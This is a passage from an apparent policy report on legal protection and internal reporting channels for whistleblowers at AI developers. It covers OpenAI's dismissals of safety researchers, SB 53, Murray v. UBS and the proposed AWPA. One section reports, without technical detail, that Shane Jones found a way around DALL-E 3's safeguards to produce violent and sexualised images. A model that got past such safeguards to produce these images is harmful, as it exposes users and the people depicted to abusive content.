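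OpenAI later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. This is hard to reconcile with its first statement, which mentioned policies on accessing information. The company may object to something else that Wang did, but it has not said what.

### What nobody has shown

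OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the recipient or the rule that any of the three broke. The published accounts do not include the Signal messages, the version of the proposal that Greenblatt received, or the authorisation that Balesni describes. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. They do reduce what a thief can find on a stolen phone, but they also destroy evidence that could have cleared him.

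Koch and his co-authors accuse OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then dismissing people for doing so. These actions are not necessarily inconsistent, because a company can promise to share information through agreed channels and still punish people who share it outside them. OpenAI may also have good reasons not to publish its findings, including the employees' privacy. But privacy does not explain why, by their account, OpenAI never gave the three it dismissed a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

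On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by November 13 and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to end its work with METR. OpenAI's November agreement with METR suggests that it did not, but does not explain the dismissals.

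### Leopold Aschenbrenner's case

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* but could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for comment. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign espionage. He says the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

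In both cases a safety researcher had raised concerns with the board and shown outsiders a document that he said contained no secrets. The main difference is that Aschenbrenner says he knew which document OpenAI objected to, so he could defend it in public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, suggests that this defense made OpenAI look worse and may have influenced how it handled the later case. If so, the company protected itself at the expense of its remaining staff, who cannot avoid repeating a mistake that nobody has described to them. Two disputed cases are not enough to show that OpenAI uses leak inquiries to remove critics, and it may have been right about either of them.

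### When contact with an outside group is protected

None of the American statutes described earlier lists a private safety organisation as a recipient, so telling METR or Redwood Research about a danger is not a protected disclosure, however serious the danger is. If OpenAI gave the researchers permission to share the information, they did not leak it, but that permission would not give them whistleblower protection. They could still have no legal claim, because a mistaken dismissal is not in itself unlawful.

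Their better argument would rest on what they said inside the company. The table shows how different hypothetical findings would affect a claim under California law.

| If the evidence showed that... | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| the researcher gave an outside group secret design details without permission | Not protected, and OpenAI could dismiss or sue |
| the researcher shared a cleaned document with permission | No leak, but no whistleblower protection either |
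| OpenAI dismissed the researcher for telling a manager that it was breaking SB 53 | Protected by section 1102.5 if the belief was reasonable, even if OpenAI named the outside contact as its reason |
| OpenAI dismissed the researcher for telling a manager that a lawful design was dangerous | Protected by SB 53 only for a covered employee, and only if the danger was specific and met the catastrophic-risk threshold |
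| OpenAI dismissed the researcher because it expected them to report a violation to the attorney general | Protected by section 1102.5, even if they had not yet done so |

A general warning that the industry is losing the ability to monitor its models may not be specific enough for SB 53. A warning that Astra's monitoring had fallen below what OpenAI promised in its safety framework would be much stronger, because it would allege a breach of law. A researcher could also have taken the same concern to California's attorney general, who opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). With evidence of a suspected violation, the researcher would have had protection under section 1102.5 and immunity from a trade-secret claim. In London, a tribunal might have protected even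 the contact with METR under section 43G, if it found the disclosure reasonable.

Section 980 of the California Labor Code may also limit the phone requests, because it generally bars employers from asking staff to hand over personal messages. It makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, if the employer uses them only for that investigation. OpenAI could probably rely on the exception for chats with a suspected leaker, but not for a general search of someone's phone.

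### A rule that staff can read beforehand

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A developer can do that without giving up its secrets. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to let staff raise risks with suitable independent organisations, provided that trade secrets stayed protected. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, attached that letter to his Senate testimony.

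Anthropic adopted part of such a rule in October 2026. In Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access instead. The Journal's report in Hindustan Times says that staff should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. This is better than a general ban, because an employee can assume that sharing is allowed unless a category forbids it. But it excludes the subject that Balesni and Korbak thought most urgent. A fuller rule would do the following:

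- Name the outside organisations, the purpose of each relationship and the staff who may speak to them.
- List the few kinds of information that need written permission, such as weights, design details and customer data, and allow the rest.
- Let staff describe a design's effect on safety without describing the design. "The new model writes down half as many of its reasoning steps" tells an evaluator what to examine, but not how to build the model.
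- Appoint someone to clear doubtful documents within two working days and keep a copy of each cleared version.
- Say which messaging apps staff may use, and forbid disappearing messages in work with evaluators.
- State beside these limits that they do not restrict protected reports to officials or confidential advice from a lawyer, and name the officials.
- Promise that lawful criticism will not affect anyone's right to sell shares, including after they leave.
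- Apply changes only to future conduct, and give anyone accused of a breach a written note of the rule, the information and the date.

If OpenAI had used such a rule in August, its investigators could have compared the proposal Balesni sent to Greenblatt with the version the company had cleared.

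## Proving retaliation and what a winner recovers

A clear rule on outside contacts would make some dismissals easier to judge, but employees would still have to prove retaliation. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and California law, an employee must show that they made a protected disclosure, that the employer knew or suspected this, that the employer harmed them, and that the disclosure contributed to the harm. The employer can avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

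### From the report to the dismissal

Suppose a tester in San Francisco emails her manager that the company has published a biological-risk score that leaves out the most alarming test runs. Six weeks later the company cuts ten jobs, including hers, and cites its budget.

She first has to show that the email was a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects it if she reasonably believed that the published score was misleading.

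She must then connect the email to the people who chose the ten names. This is easy if her manager drew up the list, but much harder if she used an anonymous channel, because the company can say that nobody knew who had complained. California law helps a little by also covering employees whom the employer only suspects of complaining.

A dismissal, demotion or pay cut is clearly harmful, but there is more dispute about subtler measures. For example, a company that excludes a former employee from a share sale may argue that nobody had a right to take part.

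Causation is usually the hardest step. Suppose the budget caused the ten job cuts, but the manager had marked the tester down as "difficult" because of her email, and the low mark helped put her on the list. That is enough under the *contributing factor* standard, which requires only that the report played some part in the employer's action. Under a *motivating factor* test, she would have to show that the report was one of the employer's actual motives. Under *but-for* causation, the strictest common test, she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had never sent the email.

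The contributing-factor standard requires the employer to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. The law sets no percentage for this phrase, but it means well above 50%. If a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that she would have lost her job regardless, she loses under the but-for test but wins under the contributing-factor standard.

### Murray v. UBS

The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in a case brought by Trevor Murray, that this standard favors employees. Murray was a research strategist at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint. His supervisor had recommended his removal despite recently giving him a strong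 performance review.

A jury found for Murray in 2017, but the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, threw out the verdict because the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. According to Justia's summary of *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), an employee covered by Sarbanes-Oxley does not have to prove hostility, because an employer can treat a whistleblower worse without disliking them. UBS and several business groups had warned that innocent employers would lose cases over legitimate decisions. The Court answered that employers could still show they would have treated an identical employee the same way if that employee had not reported anything.

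About a dozen other federal whistleblower laws use this standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024). The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would too, because it takes its burdens of proof from the same aviation whistleblower law as Sarbanes-Oxley, according to Congress Docket's summary of the House bill.

Murray's victory did not last. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. A divided Second Circuit held in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) that this was too broad, because a report must help to cause the dismissal. The majority gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower. The report affects how the company carries out the dismissal, but may not be a reason for it.

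The distinction is sound, but it makes the law differ between regions. Ten other federal appeals courts, including the one that covers California, had used the broader wording, though the Second Circuit pointed out that none had been deciding what to tell a jury. Murray asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, and it declined in November 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. A tester suing in San Francisco may therefore face a slightly easier standard than a colleague in New York.

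### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

A dismissal shortly after a report often gets a claim started, and under the Labor Department's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley it can be enough to justify an investigation. But timing seldom decides the outcome, and the case of Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, helps to explain why.

Beiermeister opposed a launch that would have allowed adult content in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed her in early January after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's Futurism article about a Wall Street Journal report. The company accused her of sex discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", and maintained that her objections to the launch played no part in her dismissal.

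These dates fit two explanations. The colleague may have complained before she objected to the launch, and an investigator who knew nothing of her objections may have upheld the complaint. Or an executive who wanted the launch may have gone looking for complaints after she objected. The public accounts do not show when the colleague complained, who investigated or who made the final decision. They also do not show how OpenAI had treated other managers facing similar allegations, which would be the best evidence of what it would have done if she had not objected.

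She might also have trouble at the first step. A warning that adult content could harm children is serious, but it is far from meeting SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would protect it only if she reasonably believed the product would break a law.

If the underlying report was protected, Sayidali and colleagues are too pessimistic in thinking that almost nobody could prove such a case. A court can order the company to produce the complaint, the investigator's notes and the executives' messages, and the company then has to meet the higher standard of proof. But the employee has to decide whether to risk suing before seeing most of this evidence.

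Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued in California in June 2026. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 for warning about the safety of its Grok chatbot, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to the company's leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job, so he has to rely on older law.

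### Where to file, and by when

An employee can lose a good claim by missing a deadline or filing with the wrong office. The table gives the usual route and the main remedies under each American law. All of these laws also allow a successful employee to recover legal fees.

| Law | Where to file, and deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | State Labor Commissioner within one year, or court, generally within three years | Lost pay, damages for distress, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
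| California SB 53 | Court | Injunctions; the Act does not spell out damages |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Court within two years | Reinstatement or future pay, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, punitive damages for malicious conduct |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Labor Department within 180 days; court if there is no final decision after another 180 | Reinstatement, lost pay with interest, other damages that make the employee whole |
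| Dodd-Frank | Federal court, generally within six years | Reinstatement, double lost pay with interest |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 (federal contractors) | The contracting agency's inspector general within three years, then court | Reinstatement, compensatory damages including lost pay |
| AWPA (proposed) | Labor Department first; court if there is no final decision after 180 days | Reinstatement, double lost pay with interest, compensatory damages |

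Californians can add a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal, which may bring punitive damages. But if the employment contract has an arbitration clause, the employer can often force state claims into private arbitration. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids this for claims brought under it, and the AWPA would do the same.

The AWPA's sponsors should clarify its deadline. Gitau and colleagues credit the bill with a generous limit of six years from the retaliation, or three from discovering the relevant facts, up to a maximum of ten. In Congress Docket's summary, that limit applies to lawsuits, but a worker must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The aviation procedures that the bill borrows for those complaints allow only 90 days. Unless Congress states a longer period, a tester who relied on the six years could miss the deadline to complain.

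The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates these complaints, including those unrelated to workplace safety. Investigators first check that the complaint meets the legal requirements. They then ask the employer for its account, let the employee respond, interview witnesses and review documents, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, either side can object to the result and obtain a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge. The Department of Labor's *29 CFR Part 1992 (AMLA Interim Final Rule)* (2025) sets out the same procedure for reports of money laundering.

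### How long claims take, and how many succeed

In fiscal year 2025, OSHA accepted 3,352 whistleblower complaints for investigation and completed 3,245 investigations. Its open cases had been pending for an average of 151 days, down from 187 a year earlier. Because those cases were still unfinished, the average time to a decision could be considerably longer.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, according to Conn Maciel Carey. The Trump administration's 2027 budget proposal would move 38 of them to a new Office of Civil Rights, along with all the cases that do not concern workplace safety. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026), Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, predicts that those cases "are going to rot". The staffing figures alone do not support his prediction, because the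 new office would receive a third of the staff and about 30% of the complaints. His concern is more plausible for AI cases, which would go to an office with several unrelated duties and no experience of judging model evaluations.

Few employees win a formal finding. OSHA's figures for Sarbanes-Oxley, the most relevant federal law for AI developers, cover 803 outcomes from fiscal year 2018 to 2023:

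| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| Settlement | 156 | 19% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 466 | 58% |
| Employee took the case to court | 89 | 11% |
| Employee withdrew | 83 | 10% |

OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes for the employee, which gives a success rate of about 21%. The figures do not include how much anyone received, and a settlement may be worth a few weeks' pay. They also can't be used to estimate how much retaliation OSHA missed, because some complaints have no merit and many strong cases settle before an investigator reaches a conclusion. Based on these figures, an employee deciding whether to report a danger can realistically hope for a settlement, but not for an official finding of retaliation.

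Murray's case shows how long the court route can last. A judge ordered a full retrial in February 2026 (Jarvis (2026), *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case*). The following month, 14 years after he first sued, Murray and UBS reached an agreement in principle to settle (Bloomberg Law (2026), *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower*). This is an extreme example, since few claims reach the Supreme Court even once. But straight after the 2017 verdict, the trial judge had urged both sides to settle and warned of long delays from appeals (American Banker, *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*).

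That verdict gave Murray $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, less than a third of the at least $3 million he had sought. According to the law firm Miller Nash, the court also awarded nearly $1.77 million in legal fees and costs, almost twice the damages. Few lawyers could afford to take such a case without a right to recover fees.

### A worked example

Equity is often the largest loss for staff at frontier developers. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which median pay for Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity.

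Suppose a developer dismisses a tester whose salary is $400,000 a year, and she spends 18 months out of work. She also forfeits $3 million of unvested shares that would have vested in that time. Including $600,000 in lost salary, she has lost $3.6 million. The table shows what she could recover before interest, legal fees and any distress or punitive damages.

| Law | Court excludes the shares | Court awards their value once | Court doubles them as back pay |
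|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | $0.6 million | $3.6 million | Not available |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | $0.6 million | $3.6 million | Not available |
| AWPA | $1.2 million | $4.2 million | $7.2 million |

Under the AWPA, she would recover double her salary, or $1.2 million, which is only a third of what she lost. A law that paid her once for everything, including the shares, would give her three times as much. Her recovery therefore depends much more on whether the law covers the shares than on whether it doubles her salary.

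Sarbanes-Oxley gives her the best argument because it provides for "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". It also applies to listed companies, whose shares have a market price, so a court can value her loss more easily. The AWPA does not mention equity, but the text reproduced on Congress.wiki allows compensatory damages and "any other appropriate remedy", and a court could use either to restore the shares.

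California law on recovering lost equity is also uncertain. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a California court held that stock options are not "wages". Employees can still claim lost equity as damages, and a law firm's article, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, lists forfeited equity among the possible awards. Kim is seeking the return of his equity, according to Leodex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*, so his case may help clarify the law.

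Reinstatement could restore any of the tester's shares that would have vested later, but she would have to return to a company that had just fought her in court and work there until they vested.

### Proposals to strengthen the remedies

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add several protections to the AWPA, including a presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could rebut the presumption. California adopted a similar presumption in a 2023 law, SB 497. That presumption applies to reports of legal violations but probably not to the warnings of danger protected by SB 53, which are covered in a separate chapter of the Labor Code.

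Employers could object that testers report problems so often that the 90 days would rarely run out. An employee who expected to lose their job could also file a report to gain protection. Both concerns are reasonable, but the presumption would change less than either side might expect, because the employer could still give its reasons. In Beiermeister's case, it would have moved the dispute directly to the most important question, whether OpenAI would have dismissed her anyway. The proposal should specify how strong the employer's rebuttal must be, because the presumption would achieve little if any explanation could defeat it.

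The case for mentioning equity in the bill is stronger, since the example shows how much of a recovery can depend on it. But Gitau and colleagues would include equity in the back pay that the bill doubles. The tester would then receive $7.2 million for a loss of $3.6 million, and the figure would depend on a guess about the value of a private company. Congress could instead double the salary and restore the shares once, preferably by ordering the company to issue the shares themselves. Issuing them would avoid the need to estimate their value and would leave the tester with the same risk of a fall in price as her former colleagues. Sayidali and colleagues suggest naming the clawback of equity as a form of retaliation, which would help people like Daniel Kokotajlo, whose vested shares OpenAI had threatened to claw back.

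An H-1B worker who loses a job usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but the AWPA gives the Labor Department 180 days before the worker can sue. The proposal would treat withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report as retaliation. It would also let a worker who made a credible showing of retaliation stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint was pending.

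Some people would file weak complaints to prolong their stay, and a slow case could let them stay for many years. Congress could reduce this problem by ending their permission to stay when OSHA dismisses a complaint. It should also state that an employer does not retaliate merely by telling the immigration authorities that a job has ended, since the law already requires employers to report this.

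An early injunction would protect employees more broadly by keeping them in their jobs while the case continues. The AWPA's borrowed procedures already partly do this by requiring the Labor Department to order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. But that finding may take months, and in *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006) the Second Circuit declined to enforce such an order under Sarbanes-Oxley. California lets employees ask a court directly for an injunction. In Britain, a whistleblower can apply to a tribunal within seven days of being dismissed for an order that continues their pay until the hearing.

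A developer would have good reason to resist a court order to restore access to model weights for someone it accused of leaking, as OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in October. The British approach avoids this by letting the employee stay on the payroll without returning to work. An American court could likewise order the company to continue pay, vesting and visa sponsorship without restoring access to its systems. Keeping the tester on salary for 18 months would cost the developer $600,000, which it might never recover even if it won.

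The most severe proposal is a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Gitau and colleagues argue, fairly, that ordinary damages hardly matter to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on stock compensation. For a developer with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million. But the AWPA covers employers in every industry, so a hospital chain with $60 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million for retaliating against one billing clerk. Fines this large would also give companies more reason to fight a finding of retaliation for years. Limiting the fines to frontier developers, and to repeated or deliberate retaliation, would address most of these concerns.

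The bill would add criminal penalties for managers who retaliate knowingly and willfully. The maximum sentence would normally be one year in prison, but five if the employee had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. Since the bill is largely meant to protect such disclosures, the higher maximum would apply to many ordinary cases. Prosecutors would probably bring few charges, because they would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, which is much harder than anything Murray had to show.

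## Reporting channels inside AI developers, and whether they work

Reporting a concern inside the company is usually faster than a lawsuit, which may compensate a tester but comes too late to correct the test. Most people start with an internal report. In 2021, three-quarters of those who received awards from the SEC's whistleblower program had first raised the matter with their employer, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. How a developer handles an internal report depends largely on its own rules, which several developers keep private. *AI Companies* calls on developers to publish their whistleblowing policies.

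### What six developers promise

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its non-disparagement agreements, and expanded it from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but it keeps its policy on other misconduct internal. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published whistleblowing policies, though Google and Meta have public codes of conduct.

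The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has filled some of the gaps by surveying the companies. The table draws on the published policies, the survey answers reported in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

| Developer | Published? | Who may report | Anonymously? | Who receives the report | Covers breaches of the safety framework? | Feedback promised |
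|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Staff, contractors and others providing services | Yes, with replies | Compliance team, among others | Yes | Misconduct: acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days. Safety concerns: notice when the review ends |
| Anthropic | In part | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Yes, with replies | Responsible Scaling Officer by default | Yes | No published deadline |
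| Google DeepMind | No | Employees and extended workforce | No public detail | Several channels | Yes, by its own account | No clear deadline |
| Meta | No | Current and former staff, contractors and suppliers, by its own account | Yes, under planned rules for AI risks | Compliance and legal staff; AI reports would also go to the chief AI officer | Yes, by its own account | None stated |
| xAI | No | Employees only, as of July 2025 | No public detail | No public detail | No sign of it | None stated |
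| Microsoft | General conduct rules | Employees | Yes | Ordinary compliance channels | Yes | No deadline in its framework |

The entry on who may report at xAI comes from an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so its rules may have changed.

Anthropic and Meta both send reports to someone who may have made the decision being reported. Anthropic's go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the framework. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, a company co-founder, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president instead. But a tester who complains about a weak biological-risk test may not know that the officer approved it, and so may not realize the complaint is about him. Meta's reports go to its chief AI officer, who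 leads the work on the models that staff would be reporting on. Senior technical people at least understand what they are reading, which a lawyer might not. Copying a board member on each report would keep that advantage and make reports harder to suppress.

### How OpenAI sorts a report

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) divides reports into two kinds and sets out a different process for each. *Misconduct* includes breaches of the law and intentional violations of OpenAI's policies on safe development and testing. For misconduct reports, an investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether a violation occurred. *AI safety concerns* include unsafe model behavior, gaps in testing and "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework". For these, the Compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough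 information. It may then pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation".

Suppose a tester notices that a published biological-risk score leaves out the most alarming runs. This is misconduct if a colleague dropped the runs on purpose, but probably a safety concern if the colleague made a mistake. The tester can't tell which, and neither can Compliance until somebody examines the logs and asks the colleague. OpenAI therefore has to classify the report before it knows whether the omission was deliberate.

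OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a separate safety process. Researchers constantly disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough, and they would argue less openly if each disagreement could lead to an investigation of a colleague. But whether someone dropped a run is a question of fact, and checking the logs may settle it. The lighter process also fits badly with the Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches.

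A tester who is worried about a test has a better claim to a formal investigation if they report that it may violate California's SB 53. A breach of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may also breach that law, and OpenAI classes breaches of the law as misconduct even when they are unintentional.

Even then, the promised 30-day update could arrive after the model's release. OpenAI also lists its security investigators among the people who may receive and investigate misconduct reports. Its security team questioned the three safety researchers the company dismissed in October 2026, so some employees may prefer to report elsewhere.

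### The anonymous channel that California requires

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, in good faith, a breach of the Act or a danger from a catastrophic risk. The developer must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar requirement to run a channel.

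Companies typically send updates to anonymous whistleblowers through an outside web platform with a secure inbox, much like the EU AI Office's. NAVEX, a compliance software company, runs Anthropic's platform.

The requirement to inform directors is the most valuable part, because it limits how long managers can withhold a report from them. Suppose a member of the OpenAI team that saw models reaching the internet in late May 2026 had filed a report that qualified under SB 53. A monthly update would have been due in late June, around the time of the monitoring alert. If the company briefed its directors at the end of each calendar quarter, they would have learned of the report days before it restarted the tests in July. But a report filed in early July could have taken almost three months to reach them. SB 53 also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could say every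 month that the report was still under review.

An employee acting in good faith can use the channel, but the Act protects them against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. An employee who makes a sincere report based on a rumor could therefore lack that protection.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's published policy does not commit to the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notices of staff rights that the Act requires. OpenAI may still provide all of these in practice. It also appears to go further than the Act by letting all staff, not only covered employees, use the anonymous line.

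### Two sets of grades

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers' whistleblowing policies in July 2026. It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as anonymity, protection from retaliation and independence of investigators, and gave 0 wherever it had no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The other four averaged 0.5 or less. The institute did not grade Microsoft.

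Google's unpublished policy was rated above OpenAI's published one because the institute gave credit for what companies said about themselves, and Google said its policy was good. OpenAI's survey answers show the risk of relying on such descriptions. Asked whether it protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups, OpenAI chose the most generous option, then added a note that its policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. The policy mentions protection for disclosures to the media only in its appendix for the European Union, and only in limited circumstances. Because Google's policy is unpublished, nobody outside the company can check its answers in the same way.

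The ranking of the top three is also fragile. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way contact with anonymous reporters, although the company's policy clearly describes it. It gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although AIWI could not find one in the policy. The two scores carry the same weight, so correcting both would leave OpenAI's total unchanged, but correcting only the first would put OpenAI almost level with Anthropic.

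The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 whistleblowing policy. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the recommendations. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer, but criticised its lack of an appeal and of clear independence from executives.

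According to the institute, Anthropic and Meta ticked the box to say that their policies explicitly cover misleading communications about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public, but OpenAI did not. Giving a false safety score would often be illegal and so count as misconduct at OpenAI anyway, but testers shouldn't need legal advice to know whether the policy covers it.

A company can have a good policy and still treat its critics with hostility. Meta scored reasonably well while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. The Future of Life Institute notes that an arbitrator barred her from promoting the book and that she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case did not concern AI testing, but Meta's AI staff will have heard about it.

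### Shane Jones's reports at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image generators in his spare time. In late 2023 he concluded that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He told Microsoft, which directed him to OpenAI. After getting no useful response, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn in December asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and he did.

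In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington, Microsoft's home state. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's board. CNBC reported that he had used Copilot Designer to produce violent and sexualised images and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He said he had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone.

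Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for investigating them, which it had recommended that Jones use. Microsoft and OpenAI had both said in January that his technique did not bypass their safety filters. Those statements addressed his claim about the technique better than his complaint about the images. After CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts that had produced the images.

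Jones's first difficulty was that one company had built the model and another was selling the product, so each could treat the problem as partly the other's. None of the policies in the table clearly solves this. A developer could solve it by keeping a report open until its supplier or customer answers, and giving that answer to the reporter. Jones's warning and Ryan Beiermeister's at OpenAI would both fall far short of SB 53's threshold.

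His route was typical of whistleblowers who become publicly known. AIWI examined six named technology whistleblowers and found that all had tried internal channels before going outside, and that the company made some change in every case. These cases can't show how often internal channels fail, because someone whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to go public.

### What the hotline studies found

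Better evidence comes from other industries. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by contacting them about four kinds of alleged misconduct. At about a fifth of the companies, he met an obstacle such as a disconnected phone number, a misdirected call or a bounced email. The working hotlines varied widely, and some had procedures that could discourage callers.

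A frontier developer with a commercial reporting platform will probably avoid problems like disconnected phone lines. It will be harder to ensure that whoever reads the report in Compliance recognises that "they excluded the runs with tool access" describes a serious failure. Soltes's study did not test this, although his method could be used to do so.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, all NAVEX customers. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller penalties. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting, roughly the gap between an average company and one with clearly above-average use, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

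The most obvious explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before anyone sues. Another possibility is that well-run companies both attract more reports and commit fewer offences, in which case the reports would not be the cause. The study is still strong evidence against the assumption that a company with many reports must be in trouble.

Less of this applies to safety testing. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment, expenses and conflicts of interest, which lawyers and personnel staff know how to investigate. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether a developer catches bad tests. A skipped biological-risk test may harm nobody for years and so produce no lawsuit, or it may contribute to a disaster that no settlement could repair.

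### What AI staff know about their channels

Surveys suggest that many AI staff would not file a report. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, published with an interview with AIWI founder Karl Koch, describes a survey in which most insiders at frontier developers did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, and about half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was serious. Wilson and colleagues quote one employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and another who thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent concern.

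Neither account gives the number of respondents, so the proportions could be based on only a few people. Employees who distrust their company may also be more willing to answer a whistleblower group's questions. AIWI is now running a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies assess their concerns. It has no published results yet.

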